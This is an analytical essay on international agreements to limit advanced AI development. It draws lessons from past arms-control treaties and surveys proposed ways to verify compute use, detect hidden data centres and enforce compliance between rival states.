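Schelling (1960) argued in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* that military cooperation with an enemy could be part of a country's defence policy. When two enemies can retaliate but can't disarm each other, their position resembles an exchange of hostages. Helping an enemy protect its retaliatory force can make a country safer, because an enemy whose missiles would survive an attack has less need to fire them in a hurry.

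On this view, an AI agreement could be useful without stopping development if it ensured that neither side could win by a sudden secret effort. It might do this by keeping the two at a similar level and giving each early notice of the other's largest projects.

Some critics doubt that the major powers share even these limited aims. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that the United States wants stability because it is satisfied with the status quo, while China and Russia want to overturn it, and that this makes meaningful arms control impossible. Yet the Soviet Union was also dissatisfied with the status quo, and it signed several significant treaties. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) offers an explanation. Successful agreements served several purposes at once. Supporters of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty pursued disarmament, stability and military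 advantage together. The parties can therefore hold different views of the world, but they need overlapping reasons to sign.

But rival states do have to be willing to negotiate. According to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, technical methods of proving compliance are of little use until both sides are open to an agreement in principle, which the United States and Russia were not at the time.

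### What inspectors might learn

States have many reasons to limit their weapons, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of its output. Rivals could in theory skip the arms race, negotiate the settlement it would lead to, and save the money. A state could ease fears of secret cheating by letting inspectors in, but Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because those inspectors may learn too much.

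In their model, state B may arm, and state A may respond by attacking or by arming too. Alternatively, B can stay unarmed in return for better treatment. B will not cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλM − k.

Here S is the amount the deal saves the two states, and A can use it to reward B. In one period of secret arming, λ is the chance that B succeeds and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. M is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under punishment, k is the cost of trying, and δ is the weight B gives to the next period. The left side is the reward B risks losing, and the right side is what B can expect to gain.

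Suppose S = 10, λ = 0.1, M = 50 and k = 1, with periods so short that δ is nearly 1. A then needs at least a 33 per cent chance of detecting each attempt. If M rises to 90, A needs at least 78 per cent. If M stays at 50 but B's chance of success in each period doubles to 0.2, A needs at least 88 per cent, so a faster breakout can be as much of a problem as a bigger prize.

More encouragingly, the model also implies that if inspection revealed only whether B was arming, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect inspection, A would learn of a breach at once. B would then get no more than it would have had without a deal, and both states would lose the savings from the deal. A state with aggressive aims could therefore still prefer to comply, which answers part of Trachtenberg's objection.

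Real inspections also reveal information such as where a country's weapons are and how well it guards them. If A learns enough, it may do better to attack or start an arms race than to honour the deal. Inspection therefore has to be intrusive enough to satisfy A but not so intrusive that it endangers B, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. In an appendix, they show that their main results hold when both sides can arm.

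Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off between transparency and security in Iraq before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that both hid the weapons programmes and managed his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance to inspection as proof that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. That goes further than the evidence, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and the American government might have wanted to remove Saddam anyway.

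The agreements between the world wars provide a better comparison, because the same governments succeeded in limiting ships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain view, so spies and newspapers could monitor compliance. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain refused to accept inspectors, partly because they would have discovered how low its stocks of war material were. France might then have stopped believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

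Jervis argues that the naval treaties also succeeded because they let each side defend its home waters but made it hard to attack the other. Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, apart from Hawaii. Together, the two explanations suggest that governments should look for limits that outsiders can check and that leave both sides reasonably safe. But the treaties did not survive political change in Japan and Germany.

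Better technology has sometimes removed the trade-off. Talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but similar talks produced the SALT I agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which allowed each superpower to count the other's missile silos from space. They also suggest a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying, although Iraq's experience shows why a state might fear that spies had infiltrated the inspectorate.

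The arms races they examine together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share shows how important the cases are, but it does not measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

For AI, the trade-off could be severe because one data centre may hold a company's most valuable models and also run work for the army or intelligence services. An inspector who could copy a model could give a rival the capability that the agreement was meant to restrict. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore look for ways to check compliance without exposing models, data or code.

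Governments could also avoid intrusive inspections by banning something easier to see. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Outsiders could have verified such a ban, but it would have been absurdly expensive. A ban on all large data centres would also be easier to verify but very expensive. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes this as a general dilemma, since almost all technology has both civilian and military uses and states do not want to give up the valuable civilian ones.

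### Four agreements in practice

The main treaties on weapons of mass destruction had very different arrangements for checking compliance:

| Agreement | In force | How states check | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | No inspectorate | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Since 1997 | Declarations and international inspectors | Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
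| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | International accounting for nuclear material | Iraq's secret programme; North Korea's withdrawal and tests |
| INF, START I and New START | 1988–2019, 1994–2009 and 2011–2026 | Satellites, exchanges of data and mutual inspections | American charge of a Russian breach; Russian suspension; expiry |

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had renounced such weapons in 1969 without waiting for a treaty, because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones.

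The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly ran a weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff, much of it under a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

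Detection clearly failed here, because a weapons laboratory is small and can easily pass for civilian research. States later negotiated a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would put defence and commercial secrets at risk and still not catch cheats. Both parts of Coe and Vaynman's problem were therefore present. Yet the breach did not give the Soviet Union victory over anyone, because the United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The convention survived a violation on this scale only because there was little to gain from cheating.

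The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which inspects weapons sites and ordinary chemical plants. Members declared just over 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons agents and had destroyed all of them under international supervision by July 2023. The treaty also addresses the transparency–security trade-off. A member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, but the host may cover equipment or restrict access to protect unrelated secrets.

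No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later held its government responsible for another sarin attack in 2017. The system was good at destroying weapons that states declared, but much worse at finding or stopping what they concealed. The agreement was probably easier to keep because chemical weapons were of limited use to armies that had more effective weapons.

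The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the broadest test. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and the treaty has about 190 members. The treaty is only part of the reason, because many governments never wanted the bomb and others relied on American or Soviet protection. Its terms are also unequal, since five countries may keep their weapons for the time being while the rest forgo them in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

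The treaty's inspectors, from the International Atomic Energy Agency, have explicit targets for detecting whether a state has diverted enough material for one bomb, which they put at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. When the material is almost ready for use in a weapon, they aim to detect the diversion within about a month. The time allowed depends on how long a breakout would take, following the same reasoning as the detection condition.

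The system failed in two different ways. Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme away from its declared sites, and the agency discovered its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. States responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. In North Korea, inspectors had noticed discrepancies in the government's account of its plutonium by 1992. But other states never found a response strong enough to stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In terms of the detection condition, p was too low in Iraq and L was too low in North Korea.

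Coe and Vaynman use the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran to show why inspection will usually have gaps. The agreement provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but much less monitoring of military bases, where inspectors could have identified targets for an attack. They argue that an imperfect deal may be worth having, and that Iran would not have accepted a perfect one.

The agreements between Washington and Moscow are the closest parallel to an agreement between two rival AI powers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not reliably find them. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories.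 The negotiators agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a factory gate that could show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of the others. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

Political change in Moscow also made this treaty possible, as Soviet leaders came to think that their generals objected to inspection more to hide waste than to protect security. In a later book, Vaynman argues that such domestic uncertainty can make arms control possible. States that previously expected deceit may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification, while those that relied on informal understandings may prefer a lightly monitored one. If so, the chance of an agreement can depend on events that negotiators do not control.

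START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each 18 inspections a year. Both countries met the limits by the February 2018 deadline. The world has about 12,000 warheads today, compared with the superpowers' peak of 70,000.

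Small violations of such limits make little difference. If one side secretly deployed 50 extra warheads, it would exceed the limit by about 3 per cent and gain almost nothing, because the other side could still destroy it. But in a world with no nuclear weapons, 50 hidden warheads could be decisive. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban.

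These treaties ended without anyone achieving a breakout. The United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile and left the INF Treaty in 2019. Inspections under New START stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences in *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*, but said it would still observe the numerical limits. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones, and the Cold War supports this. But the INF Treaty lasted 31 years and New START 15, so an AI agreement that had to last for generations would need to be much more durable than either.

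### Which of these conditions AI shares

The agreements held best when violations were slow and visible, or when a successful violation brought little advantage. Inspections could make up for some secrecy if they were narrow enough to protect other secrets. The agreements did not depend on trust, since the superpowers made their most intrusive ones while each still aimed thousands of warheads at the other.

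Advanced AI partly meets the first condition. Baker and colleagues focus on projects that use thousands of specialised chips for several months, which are more like building a battleship than culturing anthrax. But a finished model is a file that can be copied, and researchers may find ways to reach the same capability with fewer chips. If that happens, AI would become more like biological weapons, where civilian work conceals military work and detection depends heavily on defectors.

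The second condition is more doubtful. If a leading AI brought only a modest advantage, an agreement could tolerate some cheating, as New START could. If it brought a decisive strategic advantage, a country might secure that advantage through a single undetected breakout. Countries in the nuclear treaties did not face quite that danger while they could retaliate. But fear of losing control of AI could make it easier to restrain than nuclear weapons, though only if governments share that fear at the same time.

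The transparency problem seems hard but manageable in principle. The INF sensor shows that engineers can sometimes design an inspection that reveals one fact and conceals everything else. However, that solution took two rounds of negotiation over seven years, and it applied to a physical object of known size.

Independent powers have destroyed most of their nuclear warheads and all their declared chemical weapons, though they were free to refuse. This is good evidence that such powers can keep to serious limits on a dangerous technology.

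But Bostrom asks for reliability, and none of the four agreements was reliable in that sense. Each had at least one serious violation or ended when a party lost interest. If every state able to build a dangerous AI independently had a 98 per cent chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that nobody broke it would be 96 per cent with two such states, but only 67 per cent with twenty. The world has so far survived a few violators of nuclear agreements, but the same rate of compliance would not be enough if one violator could take control of the world or destroy it.

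How well a self-enforcing AI agreement could work therefore depends a good deal on when states make it. If the rivals are equally advanced and still far from a decisive capability, a state that cheated would have to make a lot of progress in secret, and the others would have time to catch up. If they wait until one training run could decide the race, the threat to resume racing will deter nobody.

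## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

Even if states made an agreement early, they would need a way to detect a breach before it succeeded. Models and research ideas are easy to hide, but the chips used to train a leading model fill buildings that use as much power as a town. Most published proposals for checking an agreement therefore start with the chips.

A few companies control the supply of those chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They think nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today. Inspectors could therefore track new chips from the factory, but the millions already in use would be harder to track.

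### Four things to establish

In the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, each state declares its large groups of chips and what it uses them for. "Large" here means thousands of leading chips or, for a job, several months of their time. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

1. The declared jobs really took place as described. A state might report a forbidden training run as a weather simulation.
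2. The models, data and code meet the agreed rules. If a state reports that a model passed a safety test, for example, the test must have been genuine.
3. The declared chips did no other large jobs.
4. The state has no large groups of chips that it failed to declare.

If all four are true, no large breach has taken place. But a cheat has to get past only one of the checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false reports but only 40 per cent of hidden sites, a cheat will build a hidden site. A 40 per cent chance of detection would not deter a government that valued victory much more than it feared the penalty.

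Checking compliance does not ensure that the rules are good. A state could keep to a limit on training and still build a dangerous AI system if negotiators had set the limit too high.

### Six sources of evidence

In a July 2025 RAND working paper, Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points. The paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, and it describes designs rather than working equipment.

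Inspectors could check compliance using signed records from the AI chips themselves. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved basic software. That software could record what the chip computed and sign the record with a secret key stored on the chip. Inspectors would receive a certificate showing, for instance, that a particular model was produced from particular code and data. A cheater would have to extract the key or get around secure boot to forge a certificate.

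Hackers have often broken the security built into chips. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. A government would have far more resources than a student, and perhaps the help of the chip's manufacturer. Many flaws cannot be fixed once a chip is made. Replacing 4 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, would cost about $120 billion.

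A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an approved program on secret data without showing each other the data. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic in which both sides could inspect the code beforehand. Such code has an advantage over human inspectors, who may remember unrelated information. But *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a May 2026 meeting of over 100 specialists, notes that current versions are not practical for the most powerful models, which take up several terabytes of memory. Users also have to trust the company that designed the chip.

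Network taps avoid much of that problem because they are separate devices on the cables between chips. They record a sample of the traffic, and analysts check whether it fits the declared jobs. Both sides would vet the design, and inspectors would check the installation. To cheat, a party would have to fake convincing traffic or find a route without a tap. Engineers could fit taps in existing data centres, but the most revealing traffic often travels over links inside the chip's package, and tapping those would require new hardware.

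*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, describes a design in which neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive splitters divide the light in a glass fibre so that both sides see the same signal. This is meant to stop the results of a secret job from leaving through the tapped cables. The job could still run, and the design does not address undeclared sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), an April version of the paper, estimates that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team.

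Sensors could instead measure the power, heat or electromagnetic signals that chips give off. Inspectors would compare the readings with what the declared jobs should have produced, and rerun random parts of those jobs on their own secure machines. Anyone cheating would have to invent a job that gives the right results when rerun and whose expected readings match the real job's to within the sensors' margin of error. Sensors reveal few trade secrets, but they are imprecise, and a strict system might need one for every chip.

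Rerunning a job is also difficult because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question. This happens partly because chips may add numbers in a different order. At the AViD workshop, a Harvard researcher presented a prototype that deals with this problem. Other participants discussed early work on recognising jobs by their power use.

The other three layers depend on people. Developers have publicly credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, three models from 2023 and 2024. In a whistleblower programme, inspectors would regularly meet employees like these in person, show them some of what their employer had declared, and offer anonymity and rewards. If each of 300 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a breach, the chance of at least one report would be 95 per cent. With 30 people it would be only 26 per cent, so a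 cheat would use a small, loyal team and watch it closely.

Inspectors could also interview staff about a narrow list of agreed subjects and look for contradictions, since the participants in a breach would have to keep their lies consistent. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

Finally, national intelligence agencies could recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers without anyone's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. But outsiders may have no way to check a spy's evidence.

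Governments could use all three methods soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. They would also support the technical layers, because anyone who tampered with a chip or a tap would need technicians, who might talk. But the six layers are not fully independent. A police state that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and would probably make spying harder too. AI could have a similar effect by reducing how many people a secret project needs.

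### Using access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, organise much of the same material by three goals an agreement might have: knowing where AI chips are, knowing that certain chips are not being used in a large training run, and knowing that safety tests are genuine. Baker and colleagues' scheme is better for finding gaps in a complete system, but Scher and Thiergart's is more useful to a negotiator who wants to know what could be in place next year, because they stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

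To locate chips, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips, install cameras and watch the exits, as American and Soviet inspectors did at missile factories. A less intrusive method would have each chip answer signals from servers in known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip could delay its answer to seem further away, but it could not answer faster than the speed of light allows. However, a cheat who extracted the chip's secret key could use it to answer from one country while running the chip in another.

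*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this location check as non-invasive and audits of the computing power that cloud companies supply to customers as relatively invasive. The paper proposes using such methods first to enforce American export controls, which would also test them for a later international agreement.

Scher and Thiergart suggest preventing large training runs by dividing chips into small groups, perhaps of 128, with slow connections to the outside. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging large updates, whereas a chatbot exchanges only text with its users. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each update takes 2 bytes per parameter, or 2 terabytes in total. Sending one update over a link of 1 gigabit per second would take 4.4 hours, and sending 100,000 would take about 50 years. Inspectors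 could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code.

Researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, which weakens this method. If a cheat could compress each update a hundredfold and send updates a hundredth as often, those 50 years would shrink to less than two days. The limit would also interfere with permitted uses that need fast connections, such as generating video.

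Inspectors who run safety tests have to know that the model they test is the one the developer uses. They could compare the two inside a secure computing environment without copying either. But even testing the right model helps only if the test measures the right thing, and Scher and Thiergart think the science of testing AI systems is at an early stage.

They also estimate how long the main tools would take to prepare:

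| Tool | Estimated preparation time |
|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves data centres | Under 2 years |
| Secure processor and sealed case added to existing chips | 1–2 years to develop, and about 1 more to produce and install |
| Chips that show their location by response time | 2–4 years |
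| Similar security inside new AI chips | 3–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart's report is dated November 2024, so some of these periods have already passed. The tools have not appeared on schedule because the estimates assumed a serious effort that has not yet been made. The timeline in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, also depends on effort. It concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they worked hard on it, and that existing hardware would be enough for some agreements. According to Baker and colleagues, grants for secure add-on hardware of the kind in the table came to $4.1 million in 2024, which is about the price of 140 H100s. In May 2026, the AViD report still described many methods as not ready for large-scale use.

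### One data centre, from declaration to audit

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 20,000 H100s and reports that it uses them only to run approved models. Inspectors first check the number of chips by sampling. If the state has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere, checking 100 randomly chosen places where chips should be gives inspectors a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If it has moved only 200, the chance falls to 63 per cent, so inspectors would need a larger sample to be as confident of detecting the removal. Cameras and guards at the exits then make it harder to remove chips after the check.

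Next, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft of June 2026, describes a procedure for two rival states with the most advanced hackers in the world. It relies on hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from data. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the data. The procedure has five steps:

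1. Taps read the traffic that enters and leaves a group of chips and turn it into hashes.
2. Only the hashes go to the inspecting state. The host keeps the full records in the building and recalculates the hashes, to make sure that the taps have sent out nothing else.
3. Later, the inspecting state chooses some hashes at random and asks for the records behind them.
4. The host enters those records into an isolated computer system in the data centre. Each state has its own machines there. Both sets of machines check that the records match the hashes, rerun the computation and look for forbidden uses.
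5. If the machines agree, a short result goes out to both states.

The host cannot rewrite its records afterwards, because the inspecting state already has the hashes, and it does not know in advance which records it will have to produce. If forbidden work makes up one record in a thousand, 5,000 random checks have a 99 per cent chance of including some of it. The inspecting state must also recognise that work as forbidden, but it could re-examine old records as its software improves, so a cheat would have to evade future software as well as current software.

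A missing record, or one that does not match its hash, counts as a failed check. If a rerun gives a different result, the host may have lied or the equipment may have failed. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day, so even one error in a million would produce at least one false alarm a day. If the inspecting state treated every alarm as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse, but if it ignored them, the host could pass off a breach as a malfunction. The two states would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate alarms.

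The last step is to account for the chips' time. In 90 days, 20,000 chips provide about 43 million chip-hours. If the sensors and records can account for 95 per cent of that, the remaining 5 per cent could supply about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. This assumes that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of its maximum. Whether that matters depends on the agreement's training limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training above fixed limits, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The unaccounted-for time would be enough for three runs at the lowest limit, but for only 0.3 per cent of a run at the highest.

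Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. At $30,000 per chip, those limits would be $60 million and $6 million for this data centre. He also wants it to take weeks or months to install, using parts that manufacturers already sell. These are targets, and nobody has yet built the full system. Cankaya invites readers to point out mistakes in the draft and describes its section on possible attacks as underdeveloped.

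### Chips that nobody declared

This effort would be wasted if the state had a second data centre that inspectors didn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is the most likely way for verification to fail.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research institute. Of about 20.2 million leading AI chips in the world, Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but it had matched only 15 per cent to specific buildings. It looked only for large sites, and a government could find many more. Koopmanschap and Barten think owners could also be found for much of the stock Epoch could not trace, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a secret stock.

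A large site is hard to disguise because it produces a lot of heat. About 10,000 H100 chips need 10 megawatts of power and fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out in satellite images. But the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

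The time a hidden site would need to reach the limits in the proposals can be estimated with the same assumption about the speed of an H100:

| Hidden chips (H100s) | How visible the site is | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very hard to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable unless concealed | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
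| 1,000 | Hard to tell from other buildings | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | No distinctive outside features | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

Inspectors can ignore small sites if the limit is 10²⁷, because a violator would need close to 100,000 chips to exceed it within a year. With a limit of 10²⁴, a site that satellites would probably miss could break the rule in a month. The strictest proposal is therefore the hardest to verify, although it leaves the widest margin if dangerous AI turns out to need less computing power than expected.

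The threshold of 10,000 chips comes from a single study, in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. The program recognised every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was tiny, and intelligence agencies can probably do better, but the study did not involve owners who were trying to hide their data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if owners actively conceal them.

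A cheater could also spread a training run over many sites. Ten sites of 1,000 chips could do the work of one site of 10,000 if the training method needed little communication between sites, and each would look unremarkable. Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, therefore rely more on tracking chips than on searching for buildings, since a chip missing from the register is suspicious wherever it goes. But tracking works best for chips made after the agreement begins, so a state that expected an agreement would have a good reason to secretly stockpile chips first.

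### When less computing power is enough

Over time, developers learn to produce the same capability with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. At that rate, the requirement falls to a tenth in about 27 months, though the range allows for anything from 17 months to nearly four years. The estimate covers models up to 2023 and is based on how well they predict text, so it is an uncertain guide to how quickly the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities is falling in 2026.

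Even the slow end of the range would be a problem for an agreement meant to last decades. At the central rate, a job that needed 10,000 chips for a month when states signed would need only 1,000 after 27 months, and satellites would probably miss the site. The parties could keep lowering the legal limit, but they would have to monitor many more chip owners. Baker and colleagues conclude that preventing a given capability indefinitely is probably impossible. In their view, verification can provide time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before they spread.

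*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreement between two rival powers. As computing power grows during the pause, a secret project needs less time to catch up with the frozen frontier, so the other side has less time to respond. Cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs each country no more than that country gains from the agreement. In Gan's calibration, cooperation holds until about month 25 if the two countries also carry out matching, verified safety research, and until about month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The exact months depend on the model's assumptions, but the comparison suggests that cheaper monitoring could add months to a pause.

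Governments might also try to slow efficiency gains by restricting research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could check such a rule. Their job would be easier because researchers need computing power to test ideas and few people can currently advance the field. AI systems will also probably do more of the research, which would tie more of it to chips. Still, restricting research would be much more intrusive than limiting large data centres, since inspectors would have to follow what scientists are working on. A short experiment on a few chips would also be very hard to notice.

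Limits on training also miss progress that developers make while running a finished model. A company could set thousands of copies to work on AI research, and some newer training methods consist largely of having a model attempt problems and rewarding its good answers. A group of 128 chips with a slow outside connection might be able to do much of this work. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that much of the danger may come from models that have already completed their main training. Cankaya's procedure is more demanding partly for this reason. He argues that totals, such as the share of chips used for training, reveal too little, and that inspectors need evidence of each job. The AViD report treats checks on running models as the more practical starting point and evidence about training as a direction for future research.

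Theft could make limits on training irrelevant, because a state that steals a model does not need to train it. A trillion-parameter model would take up about 2 terabytes. Copying it out would take an afternoon over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, but six months at 1 megabit per second. Slow, monitored connections could therefore protect models as well as prevent forbidden training, though somebody could still carry a disk out of the building. Once a model had been stolen, a small number of chips might be enough to run it, and most of Baker and colleagues' methods apply only to large-scale use.

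### Military sites and the choice of inspectors

An agreement that exempted military data centres would be easy to evade, since a state could move the forbidden work there. But armies would be especially reluctant to let a rival's inspectors in, and Scher and Thiergart think governments might come to guard the code of advanced AI as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union did tell each other where their nuclear bases were, so there is some precedent for openness even about nuclear weapons.

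At the most secret sites, the parties could limit inspectors to checks that reveal little about the work inside, such as counting chips at the gate, confirming that connections are slow or making sure that a building has no power. These checks would reveal a site's size but not its code. They would also not show what a military AI system was for, so an agreement that controlled its use would need something closer to Cankaya's full procedure. That would require an army to let its enemy's equipment examine its records, and to trust the engineers' safeguards to reduce the risk of a leak.

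None of these methods requires a body with authority over states. Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles through their own agencies, and Cankaya's design is meant to work between two rivals that trust neither each other nor a common chip supplier. Baker and colleagues see advantages in both national and international inspection. A state may worry less about spying if a third party inspects it, but an international agency would take longer to set up and would lack the great powers' intelligence services. As a compromise, they suggest that a national office employ citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

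AMC Insights (2026) argues that a treaty with many members would need an inspectorate designed for AI. It would be difficult to staff, because nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Its rules might need revising every 6 to 24 months, whereas those for chemical inspections have changed little since 1997. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers a lighter arrangement, modelled on financial regulation, in which cloud companies would monitor their customers as banks do. This would miss any organisation that ran its own chips on its own premises, as an army probably would.

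The number of states that must take part depends largely on how much computing power a dangerous project requires. If it takes 100,000 chips, a handful of governments could watch one another and use their control of chip exports to keep large stocks out of other countries. If it takes only 1,000, many more countries could host such a project, and a deal between the United States and China would leave most possible sites uninspected. The two powers would then have to persuade or force those countries to admit inspectors.

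## How an AI agreement could be enforced by states

If inspectors report a breach, somebody has to stop it, and under a treaty with no higher authority that means the other states. They have a deadline, because their response must take effect before the violator succeeds:

time to notice + time to decide + time for the response to work < time to breakout.

Suppose a secret project needs 12 months to finish. Monitors discover it after four months, governments take three more to agree on what to do, and their response takes another six to have any effect. The response comes a month too late. Better monitoring or a quicker decision could fix this. A measure that only delays the project also helps, because it gives the response more time to work.

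States could also slow breakout. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025, estimates that if states scrapped all AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what breakout requires. But the draft would let states keep their chips because existing AI systems are useful, so a violator might already own all the hardware it needs.

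### Denying chips and the machines that make them

Nvidia, an American company, designs the great majority of AI chips. Because production is concentrated in a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands and elsewhere, a handful of governments could cut off almost any country without other states' approval. Several of them have already restricted exports. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. A year later it tightened its controls on chip-making equipment, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch limits, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

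Denying a country chip-making equipment has a longer-lasting effect than denying it chips. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, whereas a factory can keep making new ones. Under the draft treaty, members could normally buy chips from one another, but every transfer of chip-making equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. Without this rule, a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

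The main weakness of denial is that it does not affect chips a country already has. It can limit a project's growth, but it cannot stop a training run that has started.

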